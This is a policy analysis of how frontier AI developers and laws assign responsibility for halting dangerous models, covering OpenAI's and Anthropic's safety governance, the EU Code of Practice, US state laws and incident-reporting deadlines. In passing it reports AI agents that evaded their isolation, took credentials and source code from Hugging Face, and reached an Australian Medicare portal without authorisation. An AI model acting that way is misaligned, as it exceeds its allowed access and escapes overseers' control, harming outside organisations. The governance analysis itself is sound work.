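- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
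- The committee can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but may observe the meetings of the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one other Foundation director had to be someone who does not sit on the company's board.

These terms give the committee much more power than the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI last updated six months before the restructuring. Under the framework, the committee receives "visibility" and can demand reports, but only the board can reverse a decision. Someone who read only the framework would conclude that the committee has no veto.

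The extent of the veto is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it considers a safety and security matter. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to do both. The committee can clearly halt a release, but it is uncertain whether it can stop a training run from starting or a suspended test from resuming, which were the decisions that mattered in July 2026.

### Two delays and a shelved model

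The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and said that the committee's requests for more information had delayed releases many other times. He said that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter testified under oath, so his account is better evidence than a company's blog post. But it omits most of the important details, including which models he meant, how long the delays lasted and what changed during them. His testimony would be true whether the committee had delayed a minor release by four days or held back a flagship product for a quarter. The lack of pushback could mean that executives accepted the committee's authority, or that the committee never asked for anything they would have resisted. The more frequent, informal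 delays are in some ways a better sign, because they suggest that staff expected the committee to ask for data before a launch and could not proceed without answering.

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was permitted to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, cites the model as an example of holding back a release to allow more time to meet the company's safety standards.

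OpenAI has not said who made this decision. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate would have made it on the advisory group's recommendation, or the committee could have required it. The difference matters for judging the system. If the committee halted the model, this was the most consequential known use of an internal veto at any AI developer. If Altman did, he made a cautious choice under heavy public pressure, and he can reverse it when the pressure eases unless the committee objects. Either way, OpenAI held back a finished model because of internal tests, which sceptics of voluntary policies might not have predicted.

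In the same November post, OpenAI describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. This closes part of the gap over internal deployment. But the company writes that its determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, whereas under the *Preparedness Framework* the advisory group reviews every covered deployment. If the new wording reflects a change in practice, the advisory group now has a smaller role at a time when there are more decisions to review.

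### New rules and new people

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The section on the allocation of responsibility is less than a page long and names no post. One subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's law, and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board of directors exercises oversight for EU purposes, is responsible for complying with the EU code. Details of who decides on deployment appear only in an appendix of the older framework.

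The next section of the document is more specific, and lists the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel among those who may propose changes to the text. The legal department runs the process, and the Safety and Security Committee receives material changes "for oversight" but has no stated right to refuse them. The company names more people who may propose changes to the rules than people who must apply them, which a supervisor used to British banks would find odd.

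The document also covers less internal use. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model might escape oversight. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework* and points out that it drops the promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. When OpenAI (2026) published the document, it presented it as a way of showing compliance with the law and said the *Preparedness Framework* remained "the foundation" of its approach. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The combination should worry outsiders, because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the weaker document, while most of the stronger promises are in the one that OpenAI adopted voluntarily.

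The staff who apply these rules changed too. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, sets out the remaining dispute, which is narrower than the headlines implied. Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle biological risk and cyber risk. OpenAI adds that these two leaders and the leader for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, whom it had not previously identified as its head of safety.

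If OpenAI's account is right, one executive is responsible for all of this work, as a regime like Britain's would require. Constantin is concerned that no single team has all the information any more. The Hugging Face case gives that concern some basis, because the groups that knew about the agents' message board did not combine what they knew. Having one person who receives all the results before the advisory group meets, and who can tell the group that the model isn't ready, matters more than keeping a team with a particular name.

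In April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. As a placeholder, the framework said only that OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that it had.

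By then OpenAI had paused much of the work on Astra and described stronger isolation and monitoring in a blog post. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI can argue that it complied with the framework because it had specified the safeguards, which was the condition for continuing. Not For Private Gain replies that the company improvised them when it needed them, although under the framework it had promised an update before any model reached the threshold. The coalition is right about the order of events. The framework does not make clear whether a blog post counts as a standard, and the people entitled to interpret it were the ones who wanted to resume.

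OpenAI promised in August to revise the April 2025 version of the framework, but no successor seems to have appeared by late November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company was still working on a framework to make this requirement official.

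The committee's membership improved in September, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded his own research organisation. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This appears to meet the condition that a second Foundation director stay off the company's board, about a month before the deadline. Christiano has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so he is unlikely to approve a model out of politeness. It is unclear whether the committee has enough staff to make use of his expertise.

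### Anthropic

Anthropic gives more of the responsibility to a named post. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, created a Responsible Scaling Officer to ensure that the company follows the policy. Under version 2, from October 2024, the officer approves training and deployment decisions based on the risk assessments, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, receives reports of violations and tells the board about serious ones. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post that month.

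Under the same version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model has adequate safeguards, after staff have written an assessment and other employees have criticised it. They share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic appears to have kept the essentials of this procedure in version 3. Because both must agree, the officer has something close to a veto over the chief executive, which nobody on OpenAI's staff has. But Kaplan also helps lead the research he judges and, as a founder, owns a share of the company, whereas a British bank would not normally let its head of trading approve his own risk limits.

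The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of outsiders who own no shares in Anthropic. It holds a special class of stock that lets it elect up to a majority of the board. It receives information about model decisions but cannot itself stop a release. If the trustees thought a launch was reckless, they could try to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them over time, which might influence the next model but would come too late for the one in question. Anthropic has disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It has not published how often, if ever, the board or the Trust has disagreed with the executives over a model.

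Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed what these people decide. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards fell short of what the model required. It no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argues that if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, those developers will set the pace and everyone may be less safe. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports in place of the old rule. The reports also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the released ones.

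The argument about competitors is serious, and an honest conditional promise may be better than an absolute one that the company would break. But the change still has a large effect on decision rights. Under the old rule, a finding that safeguards were inadequate led to a pause, and an executive who wanted to continue had to dispute the finding or get the board to change the policy. Under the new rule, executives must also judge how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. This judgment is much harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and a company can nearly always find a competitor close behind.

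### Four other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are less specific about who decides. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies, such as the company's councils for safety and responsibility. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive a written recommendation, with arguments that safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Meta's framework, from the same month, refers to a leadership team that can approve a model, ask for more information or demand more safeguards. In August 2025 xAI said it intended to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as cyber-attacks and loss of control.

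| Company and document | Proposes | Advises | Decides | Can veto | Is informed | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and the agreements of October 2025 | Staff who write the two reports | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | Foundation's Safety and Security Committee; the board can reverse decisions | The committee; employees, on request | Agents that substantially advance capabilities; any model at the Critical level |
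| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026; roles as set out in version 2) | Staff who write the assessment | Internal critics, sometimes outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Each of those two, in effect; the board through its ordinary powers | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, where risks are significantly greater than those of released models |
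| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Staff who write the safety case | No separate adviser | Internal councils | Nobody specific | Governments, for severe risks that remain unmitigated | Large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model | The same staff, by recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Nobody specific | Board and internal audit, through general oversight | No separate procedure |
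| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Research or product team | Reviewers from several departments | A leadership team | Nobody specific | Nobody specific | Limits on staff access to high-risk models |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Nobody specific | Nobody specific | Nobody specific; "risk owners" handle mitigation | Nobody specific | Authorities, for imminent threats | No separate procedure |

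Companies revise these documents often, so some of the 2025 rows may no longer match practice. Meta's 2025 framework, for instance, predates its current Muse models. Someone may also fill a role that is shown as empty. Meta delayed a Muse model in 2026 over safety and security concerns, so somebody there evidently had the power to delay it, but an engineer, a new director or a regulator could not tell who from the 2025 framework.

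Only Anthropic names a post that exists for this purpose. OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision, so one identifiable person is responsible there too, unless he delegates it without saying so. At Google DeepMind, the forum that Bovens describes would have to question a council, and each member could say the others were responsible. Only OpenAI has given a veto to a body outside the company's management. The effectiveness of this arrangement is the most in doubt, because outside directors at OpenAI once used a formal power and their decision was reversed.

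### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, who was the company's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who did not work for the company. Their power to dismiss him was hardly in doubt, because the nonprofit controlled the business and investors had no vote on who sat on its board.

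Microsoft, which had committed about 13 billion dollars to OpenAI, heard of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, to Greg Brockman, who had resigned as OpenAI's president, and to any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many employees had been expecting to sell shares in a deal, now in doubt, that valued OpenAI at about 86 billion dollars. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed on the board.

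The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they lost because they could not run the company afterwards. A board's order takes effect only if employees, investors and business partners go along with it. The employees could leave together, and a partner with the money and computers to employ them had offered to hire them all. The directors had also prepared poorly. They gave few reasons, had not consulted the senior staff, and had chosen an interim chief executive, Mira Murati, who soon supported Altman's return.

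The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or warning important stakeholders, and had not expected their decision to destabilise the company.

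The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 was therefore not a failed attempt to stop a dangerous model, although people often remember it that way. It is still relevant because any veto also depends on the willingness of staff and executives to obey it. A board may also know too little to act in time. Toner has said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch, a year earlier, from Twitter, so they could not have delayed it even with a perfect legal power to do so.

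### Can a company's own veto bind it?

One argument for an internal veto is that people inside the company can act faster and know more than courts or regulators. A court case takes years, and a regulator may not know that a model exists until its release. An internal committee can see test results before a launch and stop it the same day. The veto can restrain a company that wants to proceed only if executives can't remove it on their own, the people who hold it hear of decisions in time and gain nothing from a release, and staff comply. If all these conditions hold, the company has bound itself much as a borrower does by signing a contract.

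OpenAI now more plausibly meets the first condition than it did in 2023. Executives cannot abolish the Safety and Security Committee, because its powers rest on a contract with the Foundation and agreements with two attorneys general. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines. The Foundation must notify the attorneys general 21 days before it consents to certain fundamental changes, such as a sale of control.

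One objection is that the two boards overlap. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so every other member of his committee was a director of the company it was supposed to check. To stop a launch, a director might have to veto a plan for the Foundation after approving it for the company. The two directors who joined in the summer of 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

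One argument for overlapping directors is that they hear of plans early through the company's board, while a wholly separate committee might again find out from social media. Their duties on safety questions are also supposed to be the same in both roles, since the agreements rule out shareholders' interests. This answers the legal objection better than the psychological one, because someone who has spent a year helping to plan a product and a stock-market listing will find it hard to set them aside for one agenda item. Christiano's appointment helps, but two people cannot outvote the colleagues who hold both seats.

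Commercial pressure affects everyone, including directors with no conflict of interest. OpenAI has complained that it paused training, at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its *Preparedness Framework* lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went further. The pressure may increase after OpenAI's planned stock-market listing, when a delay could lower its share price within minutes.

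Still, both companies have accepted delays that cost them money. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while competing with Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic postponed training new models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any security incident. These examples show that restraint is possible despite competition. They are weaker evidence about vetoes, because as far as anyone knows, executives made these choices themselves, after a summer of embarrassing headlines. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, draws the opposite lesson from the same months. In a lawsuit filed in November, he cites 80 incidents and accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested the accusation.

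I think the hardest objection for a director to answer is that a company can keep the committee's veto but change the standard the committee applies. OpenAI's executives can't abolish the committee, but they can revise the thresholds, the tests and the meaning of adequate safeguards, and the committee only has to receive the most important changes to one of the two frameworks. If executives loosen the standards, the committee may find that a model meets them when it would have failed the old ones. Less formal promises can be weakened without a formal revision. In September 2026 Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November but judged that they fell short of this pledge.

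A developer has to be able to change its rules. Nobody in April 2025 knew what safeguards a model like Astra would need, and a framework frozen then would now be obsolete. The agreements also let the committee require mitigation on its own judgement, regardless of the company's standards. Two steps would make this independence more credible, and neither would need a new law. The committee could be required to approve changes to the frameworks, and it could publish its reasons when it delays a model or decides not to.

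Employees can more easily accept a veto over a single model than the dismissal of a popular chief executive. A month's delay gives few people a reason to resign, and the employees who found the problem may be relieved. Kolter's two requests fit this pattern. A demand to stop the company's largest training run for six months, shortly before employees could sell their shares, would be more like the dismissal in November 2023. Directors who expect to make such a demand one day would do well to use their smaller powers regularly, explain their reasons to staff, and agree with executives beforehand on which test results would lead to a halt.

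## Duties and reporting deadlines in frontier AI laws

OpenAI and Anthropic can change their own safety policies but not the laws that now apply to them. This section compares those laws by whether a company must assign responsibility for dangerous models, who must hold it, how soon the company must report an incident, and who pays if it breaks the rules.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers such as help with building weapons. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act does not set a deadline in days or say who in the company should be in charge. Those details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers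 who don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, goes further on responsibility than any of the American laws. It presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if it has filled four roles:

- Oversight: a board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
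- Ownership: the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or of product, manage it and delegate parts of it to the managers below them.
- Support and monitoring: at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with this work and checks it. This person may not also run research or product development.
- Assurance: someone such as the head of internal audit tells the overseers whether the arrangements are adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

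The Code separates owning a risk from monitoring it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, also helps lead its research, so he could own the risk under the Code, but someone else would have to monitor it. The company's leaders must also make sure that everyone with a role has enough staff, money, information and computing power. But none of the four roles includes an express power to stop a model. Under the Code, a company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and the company chooses who decides whether they are.

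The public may never learn who holds these roles. Developers describe how they assign responsibility in a safety framework, and must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, within five business days of finalising it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office can therefore ask who is responsible for a risk at OpenAI, even though OpenAI's published framework doesn't name a post.

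Under the Code, a company must make its first report within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyberattack, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health or property. The deadline for a cyberattack may be shorter than for a death because the attack could still be spreading. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

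These deadlines are voluntary commitments, so the Commission would have to base any fine for missing one on a breach of the Act itself. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for deliberate or negligent breaches. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

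### Three state laws

Three US states have passed frontier AI laws with largely the same wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first and has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed an earlier version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), the current version on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed in July. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the computing threshold and had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year.

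None of the three laws requires a developer to name an accountable executive. Each requires it to publish a safety framework that includes "internal governance practices" to make sure the developer follows the framework. A developer could meet this requirement by describing a committee. New York and Illinois also require developers to name three contacts, but these contacts are there to answer the state's letters and need no authority over a model.

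All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

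A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. These definitions are narrow. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have five days to tell the AI Office under the Code, but it would not have to tell California under the first category unless someone was hurt. Legislators deliberately narrowed the Californian bill. Amendments included limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

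The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified either. It killed nobody, and nothing suggests damage close to a billion dollars. METR found no sign that OpenAI's agents were trying to hide from human investigators, though a lawyer could argue that they deceived the company when they evaded their isolation. The only state law then in force may therefore not have required anyone to report the best-documented frontier AI incident of 2026.

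California allows 15 days for reporting a qualifying incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed following California. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislative leaders insisted on the shorter deadline and on a duty to report incidents that a company reasonably believes have happened. They accepted lower penalties. The original bill allowed $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and the current law allows a tenth of those amounts. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

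Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must pay for one every year from 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, consider this a significant step beyond the other states' laws. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its framework. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to addressing who is in charge. If an auditor found that the responsible executive could not stop a test, the auditor would have to decide whether that person was empowered.

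Two California bills introduced in 2025 concerned AI certifiers and auditors. Senate Bill 813 proposed letting the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and giving developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over injuries. Assembly Bill 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Neither bill would make an executive answerable. As introduced, SB 813 might have weakened one incentive for care, because a developer sued after an accident could have cited its certificate in its defence.

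### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary.

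The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, partly to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent directors will receive reports from the other three layers and make sure problems get fixed.

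The last promise could require more change at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI than at other companies. Their 2025 safety frameworks did not give any board committee a specific role in decisions about a model, so they may have to create a committee or expand the work of an existing one. But the Accord does not give the committee the power to approve or halt anything. It also lets each company choose its own auditor and methods, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

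None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government about an incident, and the Accord sets no penalty. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the Accord includes a statement that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. A new federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027. Until Congress acts, the state laws matter more, although a White House order issued before New York passed its law directed federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court.

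### Deadlines and penalties side by side

| Instrument | Who must be responsible | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts | Maximum penalty | Status, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Four roles, from a board committee to internal audit | 2 days (critical infrastructure); 5 days (cybersecurity breach); 10 days (death); 15 days (other serious harm) | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Code voluntary; Act enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
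| California, SB 53 | Nobody specific | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | The company discovers the incident | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody specific; three contacts | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | The company determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
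| Illinois, SB 315 | Nobody specific; three contacts; auditor assesses senior staff's powers | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | The company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | An internal team and an independent board committee | None | None | None | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |

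The company pays the penalty in every case. Under the state laws, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and the penalty clauses cover only large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report an incident but would face no fine under these clauses for failing to do so. Illinois and New York also ruled out private lawsuits under their laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed Illinois law has the same penalties as the earlier bill.

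The state penalties are small for the companies concerned. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €300 million. A state can fine a company for several violations, but it would need a great many to reach that amount. The state penalties matter more for what they cover than for their size. They apply when a developer fails to follow its own published framework, so the attorney general can enforce commitments that the developer's executives wrote.

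Two earlier bills came closer to holding individuals responsible. An early version of California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify the company's compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the threat of perjury, and the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. New York's original RAISE Act required companies to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but the 2026 version replaced that text. The Illinois audit rules require certification only from the lead auditor, who signs the report and works for another company.

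Frontier AI laws still affect executives and directors indirectly. A director who knowingly lets a company break one of these laws breaches a duty under Delaware law. California also makes it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a danger. It requires large developers to run an anonymous channel through which staff who work on serious risks can report dangers. At least once a quarter, developers must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. Shareholders could later ask what the directors did about the reports. But a warning sent in early January might not reach the board until the end of March.

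### When the clock starts

Under all of these laws, the reporting period starts when the company learns something about an incident, rather than when the incident happens, because a company cannot report what it does not know about. The laws differ in how much the company must have learned before the period starts.

Suppose a developer's staff find odd entries in a log on day 1. By day 3 they have good evidence that one of its models has broken into a hospital's computers and put patients at risk, and on day 24 their investigation confirms it. Suppose also that the incident meets every law's definition and that nobody is in imminent danger. In New York and Illinois the report is due on day 6, because good evidence is enough for a reasonable belief. The Code's deadline for cyberattacks would probably be day 8. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on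 day 24, making the report due on day 39. On that reading, a smaller, slower investigation would push the deadline back further.

Even an honest company may be slow to conclude that an incident has happened. Its lawyers may sensibly tell staff not to call something an incident until they are sure, and its best engineers may have other work. If the reporting deadline runs only from that conclusion, the law gives the company no reason to hurry. Starting the deadline at a reasonable belief removes much of the problem, because the facts count even if nobody has drawn the conclusion, but it doesn't help if the company never looks at its logs.

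The Code deals with this partly by requiring developers to track information about incidents, check sources such as media reports and research papers, and make it easy for customers and other outsiders to report problems. Its drafters observed that evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of an incident. However, the wording of the deadlines leaves a loophole. A reasonable suspicion that a model caused the harm is enough to make an incident reportable, but the deadline is counted from when the company becomes "aware" of the model's involvement, and a company could claim that it had only suspected this.

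Banking rules are better designed. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank must report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The second limit stops the bank from gaining time by delaying the classification. If a developer's model caused such an incident at a European bank, the bank would have to report it within a day, while the developer might still have most of a week.

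The laws also do not specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board that a team had seen in May. Courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company. If they did so here, the reporting period could begin and end before any executive had heard of the incident. A developer therefore needs a rule requiring employees, however junior, to pass such observations to the person who files the reports.

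### The Medicare portal and Google

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's models gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, told the Australian government on 10 September, and acknowledged it at a parliamentary hearing in October.

The government learned of the access after 84 days. OpenAI itself did not know of it for the first 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August it found out, so no reporting deadline would have started by then. OpenAI then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Most of the delay therefore came before any of these laws would have applied, and better monitoring would have shortened it more than a stricter deadline would have.

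The second part of the delay is still hard to defend. Measured against the limits in the table, it would have been:

- too long under the Code's five-day limit for cyberattacks, by at least five days;
- too long under the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois, by at least a week;
- within California's 15 days only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

Probably none of these laws required OpenAI to tell Australia anything, so this comparison overstates what they required. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and access to a portal does not in itself meet the states' definition of a critical safety incident. A report under the Code would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. The Code and the state laws set deadlines for telling authorities, but not for telling the owner of the system that the model entered, who can change the passwords and check the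 records. Australia's data breach rules place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which would have struggled to report an incident it had not been told about.

In September, Google confirmed intrusions that had taken place in May, at least three months earlier. Those dates alone don't show whether its delay was worse than the Medicare one, because each reporting deadline depends on when the company knew, and a public confirmation is not the same as a report to an authority. All three states keep incident reports confidential, so a customer couldn't distinguish a company that reported to California within a day but said nothing publicly for months from one that broke the law. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

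Each law requires the developer to state when an incident happened and what it was, so authorities can work out how long after an incident the developer reported it. If a developer's reports kept arriving two months after the incidents, a regulator would have grounds to ask about its monitoring, even if the developer had met every deadline.

### Early reports and accurate ones

Companies object that short deadlines produce bad reports. In the first days of an incident, staff may not know what happened, and those who could write the report are busy containing the damage. An early report may also blame the wrong party. Hugging Face would have been guessing if it had named a culprit in its first notice. If developers reported every ambiguous alert, real incidents would be hard to find among the false alarms. The AI Office might also struggle to read so many reports. The chairs who led the drafting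 of the Code's safety chapter thought the office's safety unit should grow to 100 people.

Still, Hugging Face's response is a good argument for reporting early. It published its notice without waiting to identify the model, and within four days it and OpenAI had compared their evidence and found the source. A report a month later would have identified the model, but would have left other companies whose credentials the agents held exposed for that month. Mistakes in an early report can be corrected, unlike the time victims lose when a report is late.

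Even an early report seldom arrives in time to prevent the first harm. At Hugging Face, a two-day deadline would have expired after the agents copied the source code, even if it had started with the first theft of data. Reports mainly protect later victims and help authorities see patterns across companies.

The Code handles the conflict sensibly by having companies report the facts first and the causes later. A company may write that it does not yet know something, and under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The state laws are weaker. They require a short, plain statement, and a developer that learns more "may" amend its report but does not have to. A company in New York could therefore send three vague sentences within 72 hours and never explain what went wrong. New York can fix this without another law, because the office that will receive the reports can write rules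 requiring more information after an incident.

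## Decisions taken before an incident

Reports mostly protect later victims. Somebody has to act within the response window to prevent the first harm, and a company can prepare for this by making the decision in advance.

A pre-authorised decision is one that a company makes before an incident, so that a named person or an automatic control can carry it out without further approval. It depends on a trigger, an observable condition that requires a stated action. A bank's executives might decide in March that the engineer on duty will switch off any AI agent that tries to access a system that is not on its approved list. If an agent does this in August, the engineer only has to confirm the attempt before switching the agent off.

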